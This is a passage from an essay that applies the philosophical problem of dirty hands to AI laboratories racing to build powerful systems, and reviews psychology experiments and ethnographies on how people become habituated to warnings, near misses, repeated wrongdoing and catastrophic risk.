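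Aristotle's account of character suggests the same thing. He thought people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as builders learn to build by building. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps making corrupt deals becomes corrupt. But Aristotle also thought it mattered how a person acts, and with what knowledge and motive. A leader who breaks a rule only after struggling with the decision might be forming a habit of struggling with such decisions as well as a habit of breaking rules. Philosophy can't settle which habit will become stronger, but psychologists have tested whether small dishonest acts lead to larger ones.

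### Why reluctance might protect other people

In *Politics and Moral Character*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams was mostly interested in smaller wrongs than torture, such as misleading statements, broken promises and alliances with unpleasant people. He contrasted them with breaking a routine promise in order to save a drowning child. Once the person who was let down hears about the child, he has no complaint. A politician's victims can justly complain even after hearing the whole explanation, because the politician did lie to them or use them.

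Williams mainly claims that only politicians who are reluctant to do wrong when it is necessary have much chance of not doing it when it is unnecessary. His first reason is that nobody has a special faculty for getting these decisions right every time. Good judgment depends on habits of feeling and, in a group, on which objections people can raise without looking foolish. Williams knew a politician who used to dismiss moral points as "not a serious political argument". A group that talks like this will soon stop hearing moral points at all. Williams's second reason is that reluctance is accurate. The act does some moral wrong even when it is necessary, and a person who hesitates has noticed that.

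Williams thought a leader's reluctance to do wrong must sometimes stop him from doing it. A politician who is as ruthless as his colleagues but unhappier about it has protected nobody. One rough test, which Williams did not propose himself, is whether the leader has ever had a plausible excuse for doing something wrong and not done it. If this has not happened over many years, either every wrong he did was necessary or his reluctance does not affect what he does.

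Williams also described how leaders lose sight of the wrong they do. A politician first looks for a moral reason for a particular act. When he can't find one, he appeals to the general worth of his party's aims, which are so distant that nothing in his daily work can disturb them. An AI laboratory could do the same. "The world is safer with us at the frontier" may be true, but a manager can use it to defend any product launch, and no single launch can disprove it.

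Finally, a whole profession can become hardened even if none of its members do. Williams worried that a job involving disagreeable acts will attract people who do not find them disagreeable. Tillyris adds that those who suffer may prefer to leave politics. The most worried staff may likewise leave a laboratory.

### Is the guilt a mistake?

Many philosophers think Walzer's idea makes no sense. Kai Nielsen called it a conceptual confusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. On this view, someone who has to choose between two evils and chooses the lesser has done the right thing. He will probably feel guilty, but the feeling doesn't make him guilty. If so, a leader whose guilt fades over the years is gradually correcting a mistake.

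The best reply to Nielsen is that the prisoner would have a complaint against the politician who had him tortured even if the politician had counted the bombs correctly. But if Nielsen is right, Williams's practical point could still stand, because even mistaken guilt might make a leader check whether the next wrong is really the lesser evil. Walzer's argument against Hare applies here too, though. A leader who becomes convinced that his guilt is a mistake will find it hard to keep feeling guilty just because guilt is useful.

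Joe Wiinikka-Lydon accepts much of Walzer's account but suspects that guilt and suffering may damage a politician's character and practical reasoning more than Walzer allows. This is plausible, because people in anguish often reason badly, and some will accept any argument that makes the anguish stop. By contrast, Christina Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, defends a feeling she calls "tragic-remorse" and argues that it is useful to the person who feels it. Whether guilt improves or worsens decisions is largely an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much guilt the person feels.

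Tillyris objects that Walzer misunderstands political vice. In Walzer's stories an innocent person does one terrible thing, admits it, does penance and is clean again. Tillyris calls this picture "static". Following Machiavelli, he thinks politics is a way of life that needs lasting habits, including concealment and a willingness to break promises, which would be vices in a private person. Even the torture story assumes more than one bad decision. The philosopher Henry Shue pointed out that torture takes practice, so a leader who wants the option in an emergency must already keep trained torturers on staff, and presumably must hide them. On Tillyris's view, a politician who has become used to doing wrong may simply have learned his job.

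Tillyris agrees that people get used to doing wrong but denies that this always makes them worse at governing. In his later article, he argues that a good politician need not suffer, as long as he still acknowledges the harm his acts do. His model is Sartre's Communist leader, who is completely calm and frank about the blood on his hands.

This seems right about calm, but acknowledging wrongdoing is weaker protection than it sounds. Sartre's character says that he will lie when he must, but he could say the same after losing the ability to distinguish necessary lies from convenient ones. Evidence that he still had it would have to come from the lies he decided not to tell. Tillyris himself accepts that a politician who loses sight of the harm he does may lose that ability too.

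### Whether racing fits the description

Walzer and Williams were not writing about AI companies, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that their arguments extend to racing.

The most obvious difference is that torture definitely wrongs a particular person, whereas racing to build AI imposes a risk on everyone and may never hurt anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk wrongs people who escape unharmed. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without wronging them, but that risk is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from driving, and the law regulates it. By contrast, someone who fires a revolver with one chamber in ten loaded at a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't go off. Someone who believes his work has a 10% chance of killing everyone imposes a risk much closer in size to the shooter's than to the driver's. Unlike the shooter, he hopes to benefit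 the people he endangers, and he may think that somebody else will impose the risk if he doesn't.

Walzer warns against taking comfort from the uncertainty if one believes the act is wrong. Armies sometimes load some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he fired a real bullet. Walzer sees nothing wrong with this if the execution is just and the men would otherwise suffer for no reason. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent and the blanks still comfort him, Walzer thinks his belief was never morally serious.

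Several laboratories racing one another resemble the firing squad. Suppose there are five, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, at most one laboratory will cause it, and each is equally likely to. Each laboratory's share is then only 2%, which sounds better, but the danger to everyone else is still 10%. The comparison is imperfect, because Walzer's prisoner certainly dies and the only doubt is who killed him. But a leader who finds the 2% comforting should ask himself Walzer's question about the blanks.

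Large benefits can dull a leader's sense of wrongdoing too. Williams noticed that political arguments often multiply the size of a benefit by its probability. A benefit that looks enormous can therefore seem to justify an act even when its probability is very small, and victims may find that a politician has violated their rights "for the sake of an outside chance". In this calculation, a one in a thousand chance of helping all eight billion people counts the same as certainly helping eight million. If rights count for nothing, the promise of abundance from AI is large enough to outweigh nearly anything.

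The fact that the leaders also chose their position doesn't rule out dirty hands. Walzer says that both of his politicians had, in an important sense, chosen to face their dilemmas. He also thinks that ordinary people probably have a right to stay out of positions where they might have to do terrible things. Choosing such a position therefore makes a leader more answerable for what he does there. The more important difference is that voters put Walzer's politicians in office, and his candidate owed it to his supporters to try to win, whereas nobody elected the head of an AI company to take risks on humanity's behalf. Someone who helped start the race, as Musk says he did unintentionally, is also in a weaker position to claim that it left him no choice.

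Walzer's later work creates the greatest difficulty. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that Britain's bombing of German cities was justified early in the Second World War, though gravely immoral, because a Nazi victory was a real prospect, a condition he called a supreme emergency. By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had confined dirty hands to such cases, in which the community's survival is at stake. The corrupt deal with the ward boss would no longer qualify, and the torture order probably would not either.

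Human extinction is a larger stake than any war, but a supreme emergency permits immoral acts only if they avoid or reduce a danger to the community, and by the laboratories' own account, racing creates one. Racing could qualify only if taking part lowers the total risk, as some leaders believe it does because others would build the same thing less safely. Walzer's argument doesn't support a leader who races because the likely benefits are wonderful, however good his estimate of them. In Walzer's later work, the duty to protect the community belongs to governments. If his principle applies to AI, it seems to give a clearer case for governments to restrain the laboratories than for the laboratories to carry on.

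It is also hard to know when an emergency leaves no alternative. In *Seductions of Power*, the political theorist Edward Hall (2026) points out that officials who want permission for something terrible will always say that this time it is necessary, and that they have often been wrong. He argues that responsible politicians should be extremely suspicious of such claims, including their own. They enjoy power and would like the credit for saving people, so they are badly placed to judge. The same goes for a chief executive who concludes that humanity needs his company to win.

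A laboratory might say instead that its hands are merely "spattered". Jennifer Rubenstein uses this word for aid agencies in refugee camps where armed groups exploit the food and medicine they provide. The agencies contribute to harm that other people do. The word might fit a laboratory whose careful work is copied by a careless rival, but not one that builds a system which itself goes out of control.

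The dirty-hands argument therefore fits racing as a whole only if several disputed claims are true. It fits better when a laboratory commits a smaller, more definite wrong to keep up. Suppose a company promises to finish a safety test before releasing a model, a rival announces an early launch, and the company releases its model untested. The company has broken its word, and the people who relied on the promise have a legitimate complaint even if the model turns out to be harmless. Decisions like this recur, so what happened to Ned could also happen in these cases.

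### Confession without a penalty

When a lab leader says his work might kill everyone and then goes back to it, the statement can sound like a confession. Walzer considered what ought to follow a confession. The view he found most attractive comes from Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who kill for a just cause and then accept their own execution. Walzer thought this extreme, but he kept the principle that a politician who does bad in order to do good has committed a "determinate crime" and must face a "determinate penalty". A penalty lets other people help judge how serious the wrong was. It also lets the guilt end, which Walzer wanted because he did not think that people who have lost their souls should govern.

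Walzer admitted that nobody is in a position to impose the penalty. Tillyris thinks this is no accident, because a politician who owns up to serious wrongdoing will probably lose his office, and with it the chance to do the good that was supposed to justify the wrong. During the Second World War the British government bombed German civilians while publicly denying it. After the war it declined to honour Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing. Walzer read this as a kind of national atonement. Tillyris replies that Harris was a scapegoat, and that Churchill shared the responsibility but escaped the blame.

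The AI leaders come out rather well on this comparison, because they publicized the danger when they could have hidden it, and the public can act on a warning. But a warning is not necessarily a confession. A leader who thinks his company makes the danger smaller may say "There is a 20% chance of annihilation" without believing that he has wronged anybody. To confess, he would have to add that he is imposing part of this risk on people who never agreed to it, and that they have a complaint against him even if he is right to do it. None of the statements by Musk or Amodei described above goes that far. Both men have also stopped volunteering a percentage, so even if giving one was a form of confession, they no longer offer it.

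A confession that carries no penalty might even make matters worse. Hall calls the theory of dirty hands seductive because it presents leaders as noble martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else. A chief executive who spoke gravely about extinction could earn this kind of admiration without giving anything up. He would fill the role of Walzer's suffering servant by stating the odds of catastrophe rather than by having a heavy heart. Speaking about the danger might also relieve his guilt and so make the next risky decision easier, but this is a psychological hypothesis that none of these philosophers establishes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on whether people who disclose a conflict of interest then feel freer to act on it.

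Regulation would not supply the missing penalty, even when a leader asks for it, because it involves no judgment of what he has already done. A rule that binds every laboratory may also cost his company little, or even help it against smaller rivals. Someone else would have to set the penalty, and it would have to apply to him or his company in particular. It would also have to come early. Walzer's assassins can be punished after the killing because other people are still alive to hold them to account, but nobody would be left to punish anyone for human extinction. An AI leader could therefore be punished only for the risk itself or for promises broken along the way.

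## Experiments on repetition, near misses and disclosure

Williams's claim that reluctance protects other people and Tillyris's story of Ned growing used to corrupt deals both depend on guesses about psychology. Experimenters can test such guesses by randomly assigning people to hear a warning once or fifty times. They can also count the people who relaxed and came to no harm, who rarely appear in disaster investigations.

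The experiments measure different things. Some measure belief by asking people how likely a danger is, some record attention or emotion, and others record what people choose to do. Numbing is a mismatch between these, so an experiment that measures only one can show at most part of the pattern. The participants were also mostly students or online volunteers, and none were recruited because they build AI.

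### Warnings that people stop seeing

Some of the best evidence on repeated warnings comes from computer security, because computer users see so many of them. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported two experiments that followed the same people over days or weeks.

In the first, fifteen adults aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days. Each day they saw 260 images, including 160 security warnings, for three seconds each, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest kept changing by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or growing as they appeared. The researchers added new pictures of ordinary software every day to tell a loss of interest in the warnings from tiredness.

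As the warnings were repeated, activity in the brain's visual pathways fell and people's eyes settled on fewer points, from an average of 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly. Attention partly recovered overnight. In the brain scans this recovery was clear up to the fourth day and absent on the fifth, which might mean that rest soon stops helping, but direct tests of whether the recovery shrank were borderline or negative. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier scanner study by several of the same researchers (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), had found a sharp drop in visual processing by the second time a person saw a warning.

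These results measure attention rather than fear. People may look less at a familiar warning because they already know what it says and intend to obey it. The second experiment therefore measured whether people obeyed the warnings.

For three working weeks, students chose three unfamiliar apps a day from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each download they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. They had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including charging their credit card and deleting their photos. The researchers threatened to withhold course credit from anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps, but they secretly ran the store and had checked that the apps were safe. Of the 134 students who began, 102 stayed long enough to be included in the analysis.

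At the start, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, and those whose warning kept changing refused 76%.

The decline was too gradual for anyone to notice from one day to the next. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning a student saw in the unchanging design reduced the odds of refusing the next dangerous app by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 71 warnings the average student saw, the odds in favour of refusing fell from about 8:1 to 1.2:1.

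In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.0 for the harmless ones. By then they were letting about a third of the dangerous apps through. The researchers asked the question only to check that students could tell the two kinds of permission apart. They did not ask it at the start, so the answers can't show that concern had held steady. The result still bears on stated catastrophe odds, because people who say that a danger worries them a lot may be doing much less about it than they did three weeks earlier.

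Learning could also explain why the students grew less careful. Installing a forbidden app never harmed anyone's phone, so they may have reasonably concluded that the warnings could be safely ignored. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were just as harmless for the students whose warnings changed, and those students stayed more careful. Habituation is therefore a good explanation of the 21-point gap between the groups. But adherence fell by 11 points even among students whose warnings changed, and learning could explain that drop.

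Changing a warning's appearance is easy for a dialog box but harder for a sentence like "There is a 10% chance of catastrophe". A laboratory could present the same estimate to its staff as an annual rate one month and as a description of a particular accident the next. This might restore their attention, but they would have no obvious action to take, whereas the students in the experiment knew to press cancel. The remedy would probably work better for warnings that require a decision, such as a test result that someone must accept or reject before a release.

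A break from warnings may also help. Students were more likely to refuse a dangerous app after at least a day without warnings, although this result only just reached statistical significance. If the same is true of catastrophe odds, a leader who states them rarely might have more effect than one who states them in every interview.

### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Many of the shuttle flights with damaged O-rings were near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge such events and what they do next.

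Students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. The lucky manager got about the same rating as the successful one, and both did significantly better than the one who failed. Here the people who are supposed to hold the manager to account make the mistake. A board that judged this way would not fault a chief executive who released an unsafe model that happened to do no damage.

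Dillon and Tinsley then had people operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive it through a coming storm or wait. Everyone saw the same data on failures, and some participants also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often.

That could have been sensible, because a safe crossing is some evidence that the rover is sturdier than the engineers thought, though usually weak evidence. If the data put the chance of a crippling failure at 40% per storm, a rover would still survive three storms in a row about 22% of the time, so three safe crossings would be poor grounds for doubting the 40%. But people did not seem to be reasoning this way. Those who took more risk felt safer, even though they had not lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

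Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing felt risk from calculated risk. Calculated risk is a probability that people get by applying a rule to data, and a lucky escape does not change the rule. Felt risk comes from association. Someone who associates storms with rovers that came through undamaged feels less threatened by the next storm, and that feeling influences the choice more than the calculated probability does.

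A simple formula, which is not theirs, makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose a person takes a risk only when

*B* > *w* × *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit, *p* is the probability he would state if asked, *L* is the loss, and *w* is the weight that his feelings give to the danger. Say that *B* is 8, *L* is 100 and *p* is 10%. With a weight of 1, the right-hand side is 10 and he holds back. If a few lucky escapes reduce the weight to 0.7, the right-hand side is 7 and he goes ahead. He still says "10%", and he means it, but he now acts like someone who thinks the risk is 7%.

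The question is whether AI leaders follow this pattern, which the rover experiment demonstrates most clearly. The experiment could isolate the pattern because the experimenters held the benefit, *B*, and the loss fixed. Outside the experiment, *B* changes too. If a company today takes a risk it would have refused in 2023, we can't tell from its conduct alone whether it has grown numb or has more revenue at stake and a rival closer behind.

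Near misses can make people complacent or prompt them to act, depending on how they interpret the escape. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. On PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, the researchers explained that people can take the same near miss as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. A homeowner whose house survived a hurricane because a tree fell the other way can remember that the house survived or that the tree fell. In a related experiment on flood insurance, people who had experienced a near miss perceived less risk even when they had information suggesting that the risk was high, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

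The wording of an incident report therefore matters a good deal. A report can describe the same incident as "The safeguards contained the system" or "The system got past three of four safeguards". Staff who read the first version for several years will probably end up bolder than those who read the second. Business students and NASA managers also examined near misses more critically when they were reminded that a project was important and that they would have to answer for it.

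### Repeating a wrong, and reading about it repeatedly

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) tested whether small lies lead to larger ones. This is closer to the story of Walzer's candidate than driving a rover through a storm, which is rash but not morally wrong.

Participants saw photographs of glass jars containing between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner on how much money was in each. They were led to think the partner believed that an accurate guess would earn both of them the most. The partner was secretly working for the researchers. In some rounds the participant actually stood to gain from an overestimate, at the partner's expense. In others both would gain, or only the partner would. The researchers compared each answer with the same person's answer in a round where honesty earned the most, so they could measure dishonesty without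 asking anyone to admit to it.

The 55 participants exaggerated by about £7 on average when doing so helped them and hurt their partner, and the exaggeration grew over the 60 jars in the round. They hardly lied when lying would have cost them money. In a follow-up with 25 people, participants also exaggerated when only their partner would benefit, but these lies did not grow. Repetition alone was not enough to make lies grow, and participants also had to gain from them.

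The largest lies, about £13 on average, came when both sides would gain. These lies also grew over time, so helping someone else did not prevent escalation when the liar also profited. This condition most resembles an AI company's situation, because its leaders expect their work to benefit themselves and everyone else.

Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at regions that earlier studies had linked with emotion, mainly the amygdala. These regions responded less to a lie of a given size late in a round than early on. The more the response dropped from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. Both effects were about half a standard deviation, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.03, which is suggestive but not strong evidence from so few people. Garrett and colleagues speculated that the weaker amygdala signal meant less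 guilt, but it does not have to.

Other scientists were cautious too. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading, said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the results needed replication in a larger sample. Raliza Stoyanova of Wellcome, which supported the research, said in Neuroscience News' *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’* that further work was needed to find out whether emotion had really become blunted and whether other kinds of behaviour escalate similarly.

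The closest follow-up shares an author with the original, so it is not an independent replication. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, showed 36 students patterns of dots and asked which side of a line had more. In the paid round, one answer paid ten times as much as the other, whether or not it was right. Students gave the higher-paying answer on 51% of the trials where it was wrong, up from 9% when no money was involved. Just over half of the students reached a point after which they always gave the higher-paying answer, and from then on they took about 0.4 seconds to answer instead of 0.7.

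Reeck and Ariely think these students had stopped deliberating. That is plausible, but people also speed up with practice, and someone who has decided always to press the same key doesn't need to look at the dots. The measure of "continuous" cheating is also loose, because it covers only the last tenth of the tempting trials, about five trials. A student who lied on 80% of tempting trials throughout would have about a one in three chance of lying on all five.

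They summarize a 2015 experiment by David Welsh and colleagues that may be more useful for thinking about a race between AI companies. The reward for cheating rose gradually for some participants and jumped for others. In the last round the reward was the same for everyone, but those whose reward had risen gradually cheated more, and they had found more justifications along the way. AI companies also reach large risks gradually, through a series of models that are each slightly more capable than the last.

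Research on dishonesty has a mixed replication record, so all of these findings need caution. According to FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, 19 replications with 4,674 participants found no clear support for a well-known claim that moral reminders reduce cheating. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, could not reproduce a result that several of them had published in 2012. Dan Ariely co-wrote both original papers, as well as the two on escalation. Neither failure concerned escalation, and Garrett and his colleague Tali Sharot analysed the data in the 2016 study, so these failures don't refute it. But given the field's record, a result from 25 brain scans needs an independent replication before anyone applies it to chief executives.

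Most people who hear about a laboratory's risks are not the ones taking them. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, by Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron (2023), is a better guide to how they might react. Over 15 days, the researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. At the end, people judged the wrongs they had read about repeatedly to be somewhat less unethical than wrongs they were reading about for the first time. More repetitions generally made them more lenient, apparently because the headlines made them less angry. Invented headlines also seemed truer after repetition.

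Repetition made the same people believe the headlines more and feel less outrage at them. If stated catastrophe odds work the same way, repeating them might make a 10% chance of extinction seem both more credible and less outrageous to the public. A poll that measured only belief in the figure would then make the warnings look successful. However, the headlines described wrongs that strangers had already committed, and readers have less reason to stay angry about those than about a continuing threat to their own lives.

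### Disclosure as a licence

A leader who announces the danger may then feel freer to add to it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), is the classic experiment on this. Garrett and colleagues adapted their jars of pennies from it. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from others who had a better look. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was too high. Only some of the second group had to disclose this conflict of interest.

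Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those who disclosed the conflict suggested about $24. People discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, so they made worse estimates than if they had not been told of the conflict. The experiment measured only what advisers did, so it doesn't show how they felt.

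Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons. An adviser who expects others to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel that, having warned people, he owes them less. In further experiments, published in 2011, they found evidence for both.

The first reason has no obvious counterpart in AI, since a chief executive who says "10%" doesn't then have to build a more dangerous model to offset the public's caution. The second might apply to AI quite easily. "We have been completely open about the risk" sounds like a defence of taking it, and a leader could find it persuasive. It's a bad defence, because the public cannot opt out of extinction the way someone estimating the coins in a jar can ignore a biased adviser. Leaders should feel less entitled to endanger people who have no protection than the advisers felt to mislead people who had a weak form of it, but they may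 not.

Disclosure can also make advisers behave better. *Nothing to Declare*, a 2014 paper by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, reported that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest often turned it down when they would have to disclose it, because they wanted to have nothing to disclose. So the effect of stating the odds may depend on whether the leader thinks he could avoid the risk. A leader who thinks the race leaves him no choice is like Cain's advisers, who were stuck with their conflict, and disclosure could license him to take the risk. But if he believes he could delay a release, he might do so to avoid announcing a high number.

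Public statements alone can't show whether stating odds works as a licence. Leaders who speak openly about catastrophe may already have been more worried than others, which would make disclosure seem to cause caution. If they instead speak up just before a risky launch because they know it is coming, disclosure would seem to cause recklessness. A fair test would randomly assign half of a group of managers to publish their own odds of disaster, then ask all of them whether to release a model with a worrying test result. If disclosure is a licence, those who published would approve the release more often. The experimenter should also ask every manager privately for their odds, because those who approve the release might simply think it safer.

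### Numbers too large to feel

A person can also feel little about a huge risk without having become used to it. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues showed this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). They asked people to evaluate a programme that would save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to a Rwandan refugee camp. People valued the same programme more highly when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000.

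They also asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and about 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. This implies that saving 90,000 people from the larger threat would not have justified the grant, even though saving 9,000 from the smaller one did. People were responding to the proportion saved, and each additional life counted for less as the total grew.

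The researchers called this "psychophysical numbing", a confusing name here because the participants were insensitive to the numbers the first time they read them, not after years of weekly news about the camp. An AI leader who feels nothing at the thought of a 10% chance of eight billion deaths may never have felt anything about it, in which case repetition is not the cause.

Testing people when they first hear the odds can help distinguish habituation from insensitivity. If new employees react strongly and the same employees react weakly two years later, habituation is a reasonable explanation. If they are already unmoved when new, insensitivity is more likely. Pauses and fresh wording might help against habituation. For insensitivity, it may help more to describe what would happen to one town than to convert a 10% risk into 800 million expected deaths, which only replaces one number that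 people can't feel with another.

### From short tasks to years of work

The experiments that lasted longest had the smallest stakes for anyone else:

| Experiment | Duration | What people could lose or gain | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, app store | Three weeks | Their own privacy and course credit, as far as they knew | Action, with stated concern at the end |
| Dillon and Tinsley, rover | One simulation | A payoff in the task | Belief, felt risk and action |
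| Garrett and colleagues | One session per task | Modest pay, sometimes at a partner's expense | Action and brain activity |
| Pillai, Fazio and Effron | 15 days | Nothing | Belief and moral judgment |
| Cain, Loewenstein and Moore | One session | Modest pay, at a client's expense | Action |

The app store results don't show that several years would have a far larger effect than three weeks. If refusals kept declining at the rate in the model for a year of working days, a student would refuse fewer than one dangerous app in a trillion. Nobody is that careless, so the decline must level off at some point, but a three-week experiment is too short to show where.

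Higher stakes could make people more or less alert to a risk. People pay more attention to a warning when ignoring it might kill them, and a researcher who believes in a 10% risk of catastrophe has better reasons to stay alert than a student trying out apps. But the researcher's salary, colleagues and career also give him a motive to worry less, while the small sums in these experiments gave participants little reason to rationalize.

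Years of work also bring new evidence, so some loss of worry may be reasonable, though less than one might think. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that AI carries no danger of catastrophe and that it carries a 2% danger every year. He should then put the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at about 9.1%. After three years without one, his estimate for the following ten years should fall to about 8.9%. It should fall even less if he expects most of the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. A researcher who has stopped worrying after three such years has lost far more worry than those years justify, unless he has learned something else in the meantime.

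These experiments are hard to apply to AI laboratories mainly because the warnings differ. The dialog box is the only sign of danger a student gets, whereas an AI researcher also sees test results, incidents and colleagues' objections, and the stated odds may be the least informative of these signs. Little is lost if he stops noticing only the phrase "10% chance of extinction". The danger is that he becomes indifferent to the test results too. Psychologists call this spread carry-over generalization, and Vance and colleagues left it to future research. They do review an earlier experiment that suggests it could happen. After a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, only 14% of users noticed at once that the text in the box had changed.

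Experiments from 2025 narrow the gap only a little. Reeck and Ariely gave participants a longer series of temptations, but still within a short computer task. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied AI risk directly, in survey experiments with 10,800 people, and found that headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about AI's present harms. But they tested whether one worry crowds out another and did not test whether a worry fades with repetition.

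An AI laboratory could run a much better experiment on its own staff. Every few months, it could show employees a fictional test result and ask how likely a disaster seemed given that result, how much the result disturbed them and whether they would delay the release. The results would have to be equally severe over the years. The laboratory could give some teams the company's risk estimate every week and others only once a quarter. If the likelihood ratings held steady while the willingness to delay declined, and declined faster in the teams that heard the estimate weekly, that would be good evidence that repetition numbs people. The laboratory would have to keep surveying employees after they left, so that it didn't mistake the departure of worried employees for numbing.

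## Studies of people who work or live with catastrophic risk

The longest of those experiments lasted three weeks, but some people spend whole careers near something that could destroy a city. Researchers have lived among nuclear weapons designers, studied alongside analysts who planned nuclear wars, and interviewed people who live near a reactor. Weapons work most resembles work at an AI laboratory, because in both, talented scientists compete with a rival to build something that many outsiders think could end civilization.

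### Learning to be at ease at Livermore

In the early 1980s Hugh Gusterson campaigned in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons and had nightmares about nuclear war. Then he debated a weapons designer from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at a high school and was surprised to like him. In 1987 he moved to Livermore as an anthropologist. For about two years he shared houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches, ate in their cafeteria and joined their singles' group. His book about them, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996, and by 2002 he had recorded more than 100 interviews with weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*. Secrecy kept him from watching them at work, so the book relies on what they told him, as Yee (1998) pointed out in a review also called *Nuclear Rites*.

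MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reported that the scientists did not fear the weapons they designed. Not all of them were hawks; some had marched against the Vietnam War, and about three-quarters were active Christians. One said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral, but he was sure nobody would ever use the nuclear ones. Gusterson told Caldicott (2012) he was very struck that this man would have felt worse about making napalm.

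Gusterson traced much of their ease to nuclear tests. In the late 1980s the United States carried out about eighteen a year, at up to $50 million each. A leading designer might spend eighteen months preparing for one and work 80 hours a week as it approached. The bomb exploded deep under the Nevada desert, and at the time the designers saw only needles flickering on their instruments. If the explosion was as strong as they had predicted, they had understood the physics. Gusterson suggested to Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that the tests also persuaded them, less consciously, that they controlled the weapons and not the other way round.

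A successful test shows that a bomb works, but it is poor evidence that two governments will go on avoiding a war. Yet the scientists' sense of mastery extended from the bomb to deterrence as a whole, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book. Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory whose staff correctly predict a new model's test scores. They would have good reason to trust their next forecast of test scores, but they might also come to feel that they had the whole enterprise under control.

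Strictly speaking, the Livermore scientists were not numb, because they thought the risk was small. They resemble Vaughan's NASA managers more than they do a chief executive who puts the odds of catastrophe at 25%. The reviewer also complained that Gusterson would not judge whether the scientists were right, and without that judgment nobody can say whether their calm was a mistake. Gusterson does give a believable account of how people in a workplace can come to lower their estimate of a danger because of evidence that has little to do with it. If this happened at AI laboratories, staff would state lower odds the longer they worked there, whether or not the technology had become safer.

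### A language without victims

Carol Cohn's fieldwork comes closer to showing numbing, because Cohn herself changed. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes charming, decent men who discussed nuclear war without any sign of horror.

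They almost never spoke directly of people being killed. They called destroying cities a "countervalue attack" and the people killed "collateral damage". A strike on the other side's missiles could be "surgically clean", although US government estimates of the deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

Cohn was appalled at first, but then she started to enjoy the jargon. The acronyms were quick and funny to say, and knowing them made her an insider. Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing what had shocked her. The more she talked like the analysts, the less nuclear war frightened her, and she could discuss the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. She thought this happened partly because decoding the jargon took up her attention, and partly because mastering the words felt like mastering the weapons. The language also gave her no way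 to speak as a potential victim of the weapons, only as someone who might use them.

Cohn doubted that plainer words would do much good, because the theory behind the words also left people out. In 1985 the columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that if both sides had only single-warhead missiles, neither would want to strike first, since it takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed," Krauthammer concluded. He was right about the missile count, but by then a thousand nuclear weapons would have exploded in the victim's country and none in the attacker's.

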